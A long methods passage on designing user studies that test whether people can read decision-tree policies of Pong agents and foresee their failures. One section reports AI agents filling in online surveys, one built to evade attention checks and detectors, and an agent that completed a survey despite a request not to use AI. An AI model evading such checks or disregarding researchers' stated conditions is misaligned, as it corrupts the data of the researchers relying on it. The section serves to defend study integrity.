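In fault detection, Ana sees 20 policies one at a time and decides whether each is sound or faulty. Ten of them contain a planted fault, such as using the opponent's height instead of the ball's. Suppose she calls eight of the ten faulty policies faulty, but also six of the ten sound ones. She is then worse at telling them apart than her eight correct detections alone would suggest.

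Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the tendency to prefer one answer. It uses two numbers. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty policies that Ana calls faulty, here 0.8, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound policies that she calls faulty, here 0.6. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain, the hit rate alone mixes ability with bias, and so does the share of correct answers. They give these formulas for *sensitivity*, d′, and bias, c:

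```
d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
c  = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2
```

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.5 gives 0, a share of 0.8 gives 0.84, and a share of 0.6 gives 0.25. Ana's sensitivity is therefore 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. A sensitivity of 0 means a person cannot tell the policies apart, and higher values mean they can tell them apart better. Her bias is −0.55, and the minus sign means she leans towards "faulty".

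Most of Ana's apparent success comes from this habit. She said "faulty" 14 times out of 20, and someone who did so at random would have an average hit rate of 70%, only 10 points below hers. A more cautious reader with a 40% hit rate and a 20% false alarm rate would find half as many faults as Ana but have the same sensitivity.

A bias can be reasonable. If a missed fault could cause a crash and a false alarm leads only to an hour of checking, Ana is right to answer "faulty" when in doubt. But when faults are rare, a larger share of warnings are false. If five of 100 policies were faulty, someone with Ana's rates would find four of the faults and raise 57 false alarms, so only about one warning in 15 would be correct.

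Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that scoring people only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion. They recommend including statements that are true but surprising alongside the errors. The equivalent in Pong would be a sound policy that mentions the opponent for a good reason, such as one that follows the ball but shifts the paddle slightly to aim away from the opponent. Someone who has merely learned to distrust the word "opponent" would call this policy faulty.

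If Ana finds all ten faults, her hit rate is 1 and the z for that rate is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of policies of each kind. With ten hits and two false alarms, the corrected rates are 10.5/11 and 2.5/11, and d′ is 2.44. The formulas are valid only if the impressions people get from sound and faulty policies follow two bell curves of equal width. Researchers can check the widths by asking participants for a graded answer, from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty".

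Another way to deal with bias is to show participants a sound and a faulty policy together and ask which is faulty. A tendency to say "faulty" then has no effect, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. If the assumptions hold, Ana would be right about 66% of the time. If the two policies differed in only one word, she would know exactly where to look, so the pairs should also differ in harmless ways.

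A person can call a policy faulty for the wrong reason, so the study should ask participants to describe a situation in which the agent would fail, and the researchers should then run the agent in that situation. Even a correct reason would not show that Ana would notice the fault at work, where nobody has told her that half of the policies are faulty.

### Repairing a policy

For repair, Ana receives the faulty policy and changes it. The researchers run the result and calculate how much of the lost performance she has recovered:

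```
recovery = (repaired − faulty) / (sound − faulty)
```

Each term is an average score in the game where the opponent stops moving. Suppose Ana replaces "opponent" with "ball" in the first line but forgets the second. Her policy moves up towards a high ball but moves down only when the opponent is low. If the opponent has stopped at 80 and the ball arrives at 30, the paddle stays high and misses. With invented scores of −18 for the faulty policy, 18 for the sound one and 0 for hers, the recovery is 18/36, or 0.5. The researchers should also run her policy in the normal game, since an edit that fixes one fault can introduce another.

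The repair task has no fixed chance level. A program could try every replacement of one input name with another and keep the best, and a patient person could do the same if allowed to run the game after each edit. To measure understanding rather than persistence, the researchers can limit the number of runs or hide the altered game until scoring. They can then compare Ana's result with that of random edits.

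A failed repair is just as ambiguous. Writing can be harder than reading, as with temporal logic, so some participants may be able to describe the right repair but not write it. Letting them choose from a menu of edits would remove much of this difficulty but make guessing easier.

### Deciding when to rely on the agent

In the last task, Ana decides when to rely on the agent instead of answering questions about it. Before each rally, she sees whether the opponent is moving normally and either leaves the agent in control or plays herself. Suppose that the agent wins 90% of normal rallies but only 10% of those in which the opponent stops, that Ana wins 50% of each kind, and that the two kinds are equally common. She would win 50% of the points by always relying on the agent or by never relying on it, and 70% by switching perfectly. If she leaves the agent in control in 90% of normal rallies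 and 60% of the others, she wins 56%, a gain of 6 percentage points out of a possible 20.

Researchers can also score these choices with signal detection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm. Both rates include only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's, because someone who already agrees with the advice is not relying on it. In the Pong version, leaving the agent in control is a hit in normal rallies and a false alarm in the others. Ana's d′, the z-score of her hit rate minus the z-score of her false-alarm rate, is z(0.9) − z(0.6), or 1.03.

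When a person and an agent act at the same time, as in the Minecraft study, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team completes the task and how often its members get in each other's way. They note that a team can succeed without any explanation. Ana could also learn to take over by watching the agent lose, without understanding the policy.

This task is still necessary because people who can predict an AI system well may not use one well. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 24 pictures of food and a simulated AI that judged whether the share of fat on each plate was above a certain percentage. The AI was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed four similar plates as examples, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

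In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this prediction a "proxy task" because it stands in for real use of the system. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them received both the AI's recommendation and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding about the food |
|---|---|---|
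| Trusted the AI with examples more | 58% | 35% |
| Preferred the AI with examples | 62% | 37% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with examples | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred the examples, while people who had to make their own decisions preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the second group overruled the AI's mistakes more often when they saw the examples. The prediction task did not reveal this difference.

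Buçinca and colleagues think that prediction forces people to study an explanation, whereas people making decisions can ignore it. They repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiments differed in more than the question: only the people making predictions learned the true fat content, and only the explanations shown to people making decisions included the AI's recommendation. The result on mistakes also rests on just three errors per person for each kind of explanation. And neither explanation was a complete written policy, so researchers cannot infer from the study which of the tasks for Pong would mislead them. Still, the study shows that success at prediction does not prove that people will rely on an AI well.

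The decision experiment also shows why a human-AI team's accuracy should be compared with that of the AI alone. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendations and 74% with explanations added. The explanations helped, but the AI alone would have been right about as often.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the same decisions. Eight of them preferred the examples, as in the prediction experiment, possibly because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. A study of reliance should therefore not ask participants to comment while they work.

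### Scoring confidence

Ana was wrong about the altered games, but it also matters how sure she was, because someone who knows they are guessing can ask for help. A study can ask participants for the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their answer is correct. Labels such as "confident" are hard to score because they do not correspond to a particular chance of being right. The table shows four of Ana's predictions.

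| Ana's prediction | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copes when the opponent stops | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.81 |
| The agent fails when it cannot see the ball | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.64 |
| The agent copes when the score display disappears | 0.9 | Right | 0.01 |
| The agent copes when the game starts at 10–10 | 0.6 | Right | 0.16 |

The squared error is (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average of these errors is called the *Brier score*, after Brier's discussion of how to check weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Lower is better. Ana scored 0.405, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have scored by putting her confidence at 0.5 each time, as someone who knew nothing would.

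Participants get the best expected Brier score by reporting their true confidence. Lower scores are better. If Ana believes she has a 70% chance of being right, she can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. Ana's average confidence was 0.80 and she was right half the time, so she was overconfident by 30 percentage points. Good calibration does not require understanding, since a person who guesses and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A study should therefore report accuracy and the Brier score alongside calibration.

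### The case for keeping ratings

Many studies still rely on what people think of an explanation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a survey in which 12 people read two explanations and answered the question "Does this explanation make sense?" For each explanation, nine said yes without reservation. Ana would also say that the Pong policy makes sense, so these answers are useful feedback on the wording but don't show whether people understood what they read.

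Gyevnar and Towers object that such answers can depend on how the question is phrased and who answers it. They also criticise researchers who call an explanation successful on this basis without testing it for its purpose. They judge an explanation by whether it is "actionable", meaning that it can change what people do. But a misleading explanation can change behaviour too, so a study has to measure whether people do better.

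Hase and Bansal found no link between ratings and accuracy. For film reviews, an increase from 4 to 5 on their seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A small link could exist, but researchers could not confidently use it to choose between explanations.

Buçinca and colleagues recommend ratings as a complement to performance measures. Gyevnar and Towers say that ratings help predict whether people will adopt an explanation, and that researchers can compare ratings with results to find explanations that make people confident in false beliefs. In Ana's case, researchers could detect her overconfidence only by asking how confident she is.

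Asking participants about effort is useful because two formats can lead to equally good answers even when one is far more tiring. Response time is an objective alternative, but Gyevnar and Towers call it very noisy. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues compared response times for right and wrong answers and found a significant difference for only one of the four kinds of explanation. Four tests at the usual 5% threshold have an almost one in five chance of producing at least one significant result by accident. A long response time can also mean either confusion or careful thought.

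Trust ratings should be read differently from satisfaction ratings because more trust is not always better. Ana should trust the Pong agent in the normal game and distrust it when the opponent stops. Researchers could therefore ask participants to rate their trust in both situations, or in both a sound and a faulty agent, and score the difference. If Ana gives 4.1 out of 5 in one situation and 4.0 in the other, the policy has not helped her decide when to trust the agent, even though her average rating is high.

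## How to design a study that could settle the question

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) shortens tree policies and uses the number of leaves as a proxy for interpretability. It does not test which measures correlate with human understanding and defers that question to future user studies. Most existing studies lack the comparisons needed to answer it. Qian and colleagues, for example, used only one game and one tree to reduce the burden on participants, but a study with one tree cannot show whether having a tree helps.

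The study planned here mainly tests whether reading an agent's policy helps people foresee when the agent will fail. It uses the altered-environment task, with faults that the researchers plant. Scores in the examples are invented unless a source is named.

### Two agents that differ only when the game changes

One Pong agent moves its paddle towards the height of the ball, and another moves its paddle towards the height of the opponent's paddle. Both do well in normal play because the two heights nearly coincide. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* includes a version of Pong, *LazyEnemy*, in which the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. In that version, only the agent that follows the ball still reaches it.

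Participants first watch an agent play normally. They then see a picture in which the opponent has just hit the ball, and are told in the caption that the opponent will not move again. They predict whether the agent "returns it" or "misses it". A line on the picture shows where the ball will arrive, so that participants don't answer wrongly because they misjudged its path. Any written policy stays on the screen, so that forgetting it isn't mistaken for failing to understand it.

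The researchers run each agent 100 times in every situation to establish the right answers. They keep only situations in which the agent does the same thing in at least 95 runs.

A participant scores a hit by answering "misses it" for the faulty agent, and a false alarm by giving the same answer for the sound one. The main score, called the gap, is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A group with 65% hits and 40% false alarms has a gap of 25 points. A group that distrusts every agent might also have 65% hits, but with 65% false alarms its gap would be 0.

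The two agents must match in everything except the fault:

- **Score.** Over 1,000 normal games, their average results should differ by less than one point, and the videos should show equally good play. Otherwise people could pick out the faulty agent as the weaker player.
- **Fidelity.** The trees control the agents directly, so nobody gets an answer wrong because of an inexact surrogate.
- **Size.** Both trees have the same number of tests in the same layout. Otherwise a difference between the agents could come from the length of the text.
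- **Reading time.** Everyone gets two minutes with each agent, and the button to continue appears only then. Otherwise a group with more to read might do better just because it spent longer on the task.

The two small trees have only two tests each, so a suspicious reader could spot the faulty one by the word "opponent". The study therefore adds a pair of larger trees with about 30 tests each. Both mention the ball, the agent's paddle and the opponent, with the number of mentions matched as closely as possible, so a reader has to work out what each object is used for. The sound agent uses the opponent's height to aim its shots away from the opponent. The faulty one follows the opponent, but uses the ball's position to decide when to go back to the middle.

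Adding a second game reduces the risk that the results depend on Pong, where most people already expect a paddle to follow the ball. The small grid with lava that Marton and colleagues used would work well. One decision tree steers the agent toward the goal and the other steers it along the wall, and both reach the goal when it is in its usual corner. The researchers then move the goal and ask participants whether the agent will reach it.

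This makes six agents, in three pairs. Each participant answers four questions about each agent, so 12 answers concern faulty agents and 12 concern sound ones. The agents appear in random order, except that the two in a pair never appear back to back, because the contrast between them would show people where to look. Someone who notices the shortcut in one tree may still look for it in the next, so the researchers should also report the answers about the first agent each person saw.

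### Six groups and what their differences mean

The computer assigns each participant at random to one of six groups. Everyone sees the same videos of normal play, but what accompanies the videos differs by group.

| Group | Shows the rule | Identifies the objects | Adds something to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | No | No | No |
| Placebo text | No | No | Yes |
| List of inputs | No | Yes | Yes |
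| Tree without names | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tree with names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neural agent with saliency map | No | By marking them in the picture | Yes |

The tree without names replaces "ball" and "opponent" with codes such as F1 and F2, which are reassigned for each agent. Its leaves are still labelled "move up" or "move down", because removing the action names too would change two things at once.

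The group given the list of inputs reads a single sentence, such as "This agent uses the height of its own paddle and the height of the opponent's paddle." Without this group, researchers could credit the tree with a benefit that the list alone would provide. For example, people who read the small faulty tree may notice only that it doesn't use the ball, which the list would show just as well.

Suppose the gaps are 0 points for video only, 1 for the placebo, 15 for the list, 3 for the tree without names, 25 for the tree with names, and 10 for the saliency map. Researchers could then answer five separate questions, each with one comparison.

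- *Does the mere presence of an explanation help?* Placebo minus video only is 1 point, so it hardly does.
- *Do object names help?* The named tree minus the unnamed tree is 22 points.
- *Does the symbolic form help?* The named tree minus the list is 10 points. Both name the objects, but only the tree gives the rule.
- *Does the readable policy help overall?* The named tree minus the placebo is 24 points. The list achieves 14 of these by itself.
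- *Does it help more than a common explanation of a neural agent?* The named tree minus the saliency map is 15 points.

In this example, a paper that compared only the named tree with the video would report a 25-point gain for symbolic policies, although more than half of that gain came from naming the inputs. The results for the larger trees would show whether the rule matters more there, since the sound and faulty agents have the same list.

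An ordinary neural agent would behave differently from the trees, so if the saliency group were shown one, a difference in scores could come from the agent rather than from the explanation. The researchers can avoid this by training a network to imitate each tree from the pixels, which reverses the usual direction of distillation. The training has to include games in which the opponent stops, because in normal play a network could copy the opponent-following tree almost perfectly by tracking the ball. The network is acceptable if it chooses the same action as the tree in at least 99% of states, in both versions of the game, and gets the same result as the tree in every test situation.

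This arrangement probably favours the saliency map, because a network that has learned to ignore the ball should produce a clearer map than those in the SCoBots paper, which marked the ball and both paddles. If the named tree still does better, the result will be harder to dismiss.

### Why the study needs a placebo

The idea of an empty explanation comes from a 1978 social psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues. A researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. For small requests, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the researcher said only that they had to make copies, which added no information.

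Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a simulated app that recommended meals. One group of ten people saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebos, such as a statement that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. Participants rated whether they felt they had understood how the algorithm arrived at its results. The median answer was 4 out of 5 in both groups with explanations and 3 in the group without. The placebo also seemed to affect what people chose. When the app recommended a salad for someone who disliked salad, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody in the group without did. Groups of ten are too small for firm conclusions, and all 30 people had a background in IT. Eiband and colleagues recommend that later studies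 include a placebo as a baseline.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used the same three kinds of group to teach chess tactics. The placebo explanation stated that a recommended move was the most advantageous one, while the informative explanation gave a reason, such as that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook together. People were about equally satisfied with both, but the informative explanations improved their play more. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) repeats the design with a decision about when to start claiming Social Security. A study therefore needs a placebo to interpret ratings. A placebo may matter less for predictions, but the Pong study can check this by adding one group.

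*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of placebo, an explanation taken from another case. Its readers were language models, which became more confident when given a text, whatever its content. This kind of placebo would be a mistake in the Pong study, because an explanation of another agent would be false rather than empty and could make people do worse than the video group. A better text would be: "The agent receives information about the game at every step. It uses this information to choose how to move its paddle, and it has learned to make choices that lead to a good score." People who have watched the video already know all of this. Longer versions can accompany the larger trees.

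### Participants, training and pay

The study needs three kinds of reader, because other people may not understand a policy that programmers do. Each group is half lay users and half programmers. A smaller number of domain experts see only the named tree or the placebo. In Pong, an expert is someone who knows how the built-in opponent behaves, since readers need that knowledge to see why following the opponent usually works.

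The study should use tests to sort participants into groups by expertise, because self-ratings can be unreliable. Some participants in the study by Siu and colleagues counted everyday arithmetic as knowledge of formal logic, and the researchers had to lower those participants' ratings after reading their explanations. Shymanski and colleagues found no evidence that people's ratings of their own chess skill matched their performance. To identify programmers, it would be enough to show participants a few short pieces of code and ask what each one prints. To identify experts in the game, the study could have participants play a short match against the built-in opponent and describe how it moves.

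All participants then learn to read a decision tree about an unrelated subject, such as when to water a plant. They practise with feedback until they trace nine out of ten cases correctly. With three possible answers per case, someone who guesses has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of passing a given attempt. The comprehension check in Towers and colleagues' survey was much easier to pass, because it removed only people who got both questions wrong. With the stricter standard, the researchers can rule out an inability to read trees as the reason people failed at Pong.

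All participants have to complete the same training before random assignment. If only the tree groups took the test, they would lose their weakest readers and the video group would not. The tree groups would then do better even if the trees were useless.

Participants receive a fixed payment and a bonus for each right answer. The bonus must be the same for both possible answers, or people will lean towards the one that pays more. In Shymanski and colleagues' pilot study, people earned a bonus only for puzzles they solved without a mistake, and they stopped being careful after their first one. The researchers then switched to deducting a fifth of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake. Paying for each prediction separately also avoids this problem.

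Before answering questions about the changed game, participants describe a situation in which they think the agent would lose the ball. The researchers then run the agent in that situation to see whether it does. This shows whether participants notice the weakness before the later questions hint at it.

### Keeping AI assistants out of the answers

A participant could paste the tree into a chatbot and copy its answer. People in the video and placebo groups have nothing useful to paste, so AI help would raise the tree groups' scores in particular and look like evidence that people can understand the policies. Similarly, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that language models may respond differently across experimental conditions.

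How much this matters depends on where the participants are recruited. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones on two recruitment websites. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because these people either copied questions and pasted in text from elsewhere or admitted using AI. If nobody in the named-tree group understands the tree, but a chatbot achieves 95% hits and 5% false alarms, the group's gap between hits and false alarms rises from 0 to 7 points when 8% of the group use the chatbot, and to 75 points when 83.7% do.

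Other estimates for Mechanical Turk are lower, partly because they measure something different. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, searched for AI agents that fill in a whole survey. They used five tests, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. These tests flagged 41.0% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 6.0% on Prolific, compared with 2.4% of people surveyed in person. The researchers note that the tests may miss people who write their own answers with some help from AI.

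*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports even lower figures from 5,200 respondents: 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% everywhere else. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific paid for this research and created the detector, which outside researchers cannot check. Zhang and colleagues' result for Prolific gives the research some independent support. But the same research found signs that people use AI to help with their answers, particularly when questions are open-ended or difficult. This is the greater danger for the Pong study because most of its questions are difficult.

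The usual safeguards against AI respondents are weak. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It can also describe images and stills from videos, so showing the tree as a picture would not stop it. Response times do not reliably show whether a respondent is human either, according to *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. An expert with full knowledge of Zhang and colleagues' tests built an agent that the tests never caught. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 the survey paid, but a 45-minute study with bonuses pays much more, so cost would be less of a deterrent.

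The main study should therefore take place in a supervised computer room, with phones put away and no other websites available. Rilla and colleagues regard live, supervised sessions as the most reliable check, though these take a lot of staff time. Domain experts who live far away can take part by video call while sharing their screens. All participants agree in writing at the start not to use AI. At the end, the researchers ask whether they used any and promise that the answer will not affect their pay.

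The study could later be replicated online. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Prolific, asking people not to use AI reduced suspected use from 8% to none, but with only 50 people in each version, the difference could be due to chance. After reading the request, Claude refused to complete the survey in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's agent still finished it in seven of 30.

In practice, many professionals would use an AI assistant to help them read a policy. The study could let another group of participants use one, but their scores would have to be compared with the score the assistant gets alone.

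### The statistical model

The analysis has to allow for the fact that some people are better at the task than others and some questions are easier than others. A logistic model with a random effect for each person and each question does this:

```
logit(p) = a[g] + b[g] × F + u[i] + v[j]

u[i] ~ Normal(0, σu²)        v[j] ~ Normal(0, σv²)
```

Here *p* is the probability that person *i*, in group *g*, answers "misses it" to question *j*, and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). *F* is 1 if the question is about a faulty agent and 0 if it is about a sound one. The term *u* is a person's general tendency to say "misses it", and *v* is a question's general tendency to get that answer. The model assumes both follow a bell curve centered on 0.

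The important number is *b*, which measures how well a group can tell the agents apart. For an average person and question, a false-alarm rate of 40% gives *a* = −0.41. If the hit rate is 65%, *a* + *b* is 0.62, so *b* is 1.02. *b* is 0 in the group that says "misses it" 65% of the time about every agent. The five comparisons are differences in *b* between groups, which the researchers can convert back into percentage points.

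The full model also includes the size of the tree, the game and the kind of reader. It lets *b* vary between people and between questions, since a tree may help some people more than others and only in some situations. The study needs 20 situations for each of the three pairs, with a random selection for each participant, so that the result applies to situations in general and does not depend on a few unusual ones.

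An ordinary logistic regression, like the one Siu and colleagues used, treats all of a person's answers as independent. Their participants judged 30 cases each, and the number of right answers had a standard deviation of 6.1, compared with about 2.7 if the answers had been independent. The variance was therefore five times as large as independence implies, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14 between two answers by the same person. Ignoring this correlation makes it too easy to find differences between kinds of people.

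### How many people the study needs

Suppose first that each person answers one question about a faulty agent, and that the study has to tell a hit rate of 40% from one of 65%. By convention, it should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power) and a 5% chance of a false positive in either direction. The number of people per group is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.65 − 0.40)²  =  59
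```

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For comparison, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tested explanations of an agent's failures with groups of 33 and 37. With one yes-or-no answer per person, groups of that size could reliably detect a rise from 40% only if it went to about 72%.

Collecting more answers per person reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The *design effect* measures this loss. With 12 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it is 1 + (12 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.1. One person's 12 answers are then worth 12 / 2.1, or about 5.7, answers from different people, so each group would need 11 people instead of 59.

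Eleven is far too few for this study because the main score also depends on the false-alarm rate, which has its own sampling error. The study also makes five comparisons, so each must meet a stricter significance level. A gain smaller than 25 points could still matter, too.

| What the study has to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Hit rate of 65% rather than 40%, one answer each | 59 |
| The same, 12 answers each | 11 |
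| A difference of 25 points in the gap | 21 |
| The same, at the stricter level for five comparisons | 31 |
| A difference of 10 points in the gap, at that level | 196 |
| The same, if the correlation is 0.14 | 237 |

The last four rows assume false-alarm rates of 40% and 12 answers about each kind of agent. Recruiting 240 people per group, half lay users and half programmers, would be enough for the last row. That makes 1,440 people in total, or 72 sessions in a room with 20 computers. With about 30 domain experts in each of their two groups, the study could detect only a large effect among experts.

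These formulas don't account for the fact that a tree may help more with some questions than with others. Before recruiting, the researchers should therefore run a small pilot, simulate the whole study many times with the full model, and count how many of the simulated studies detect a 10-point difference.

### Several comparisons and the evidence for "no difference"

Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. *Holm's method* keeps this chance at 5%. The researchers sort the five p-values, compare the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its limit. Such corrections can change a study's conclusions. Siu and colleagues found a difference between people who knew formal methods and people who did not, with a p-value of 0.025, but did not count it as significant because their limit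 for three tests was 0.017.

A nonsignificant result does not prove that two groups are equal. In one test, for example, Lukassen and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on accuracy, but the odds of a right answer could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.69 to 2.18 times as high with the explanations as without them. Only about 35% of the estimated probability lay in the range they had defined as practically no effect.

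An *equivalence test* deals with this by assuming that the groups differ until the data show otherwise. The researchers decide in advance how small a difference must be to not matter, here less than 10 points. They call two groups equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10. Suppose the named tree beats the list by 2 points. With 240 people per group, the interval runs from about −3 to +7, so any benefit of the tree is too small to matter. With 30 per group, it runs from about −12 to +16, so the study is inconclusive.

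The 10-point limit is a judgement, and researchers who chose it after seeing the data could make almost any result look like equivalence. They should therefore *preregister* the study by publishing the hypotheses, the main score, the model, the limit and the rules for excluding people before collecting any data. This also prevents them from choosing subgroups after seeing the data, as Paleja and colleagues did with their Minecraft players.

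The secondary measures, including confidence (scored with the Brier score) and ratings of understanding, also belong in the preregistration. If the placebo raises the ratings but leaves the gap at 0, the study will have directly measured how much people's impression of their understanding can differ from their actual understanding.

### What the possible results would mean

In this table, "better" means a significant difference of at least 10 points in the gap, and "equivalent" means the groups pass the equivalence test.

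| Result | Meaning for the claim |
|---|---|
| The named tree is better than the placebo, the list and the saliency map, for both sizes and both games | Strong support. The written rule helps people foresee failures, and it does so better than a common explanation of a neural agent. |
| The named tree is better than the placebo but equivalent to the list | Naming the inputs helps, and writing the policy as a tree adds nothing important. This supports object-centric policies but not symbolic ones. |
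| The trees with and without names are equivalent, and both are better than the placebo | The symbolic form helps even when readers do not know what the inputs are. |
| The named tree is better than the placebo only for the small trees | The claim holds for policies of a few lines. Calling a tree of 30 tests interpretable would need other evidence. |
| The named tree is better than the placebo only among programmers | The policy is interpretable to programmers, and papers should say so. |
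| The named tree and the placebo are equivalent | The claim fails for this task. People who could trace a tree did not understand the agent any better for having one. |
| The named tree and the saliency map are equivalent, and both are better than the placebo | Both explanations help, and a readable policy has no important advantage over the map. |
| The placebo is better than video only | Studies that compared an explanation with none may have overstated its benefit. |
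| A difference is neither significant nor small enough for equivalence | The question stays open, and a larger study is needed. |

Several of these results can occur together. The table also shows only differences between groups, and a group can do clearly better than another and still do poorly. A group with 65% hits misses the fault about one time in three. A company that wants people to approve policies before use would have to decide what hit rate it needs, and few would accept 65%.

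### What the study would leave open

Pong and a small grid are toy games whose rules fit in a sentence, and everyone can see what counts as failure. To predict what will go wrong with a factory scheduler or a vehicle, a person reading its policy has to know much more about its surroundings. Showing that people can predict an agent's failures in Pong would therefore not show that they can do so for such systems. It would be more informative to find that they cannot predict failures in Pong, because they probably could not predict those of a more complicated agent either.

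That argument is weaker if people fail only because they had too little time. Two minutes is short for a tree of 30 tests, and an engineer might spend days on a policy. The researchers could give another group of programmers 20 minutes with each of the larger trees. If their gap is much wider, the obstacle is time. If it is not, the result is stronger evidence against the claim than the main study alone could provide.

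Even the larger trees are small next to VIPER's 769-node tree for Pong. The researchers also write the trees by hand to control the fault, and people probably find hand-written trees tidier than learned ones. The results would not automatically apply to programs, formulas or logical rules, which need their own versions of the study. Three pairs of agents are too few to estimate how much the benefit varies between policies, however many people take part, so other groups would have to repeat the study with their own policies.

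Participants also expect faults, unlike someone supervising a reliable agent at work. The open question about how the agent could lose the ball is closer to that situation, but it still reveals that there is something to find.
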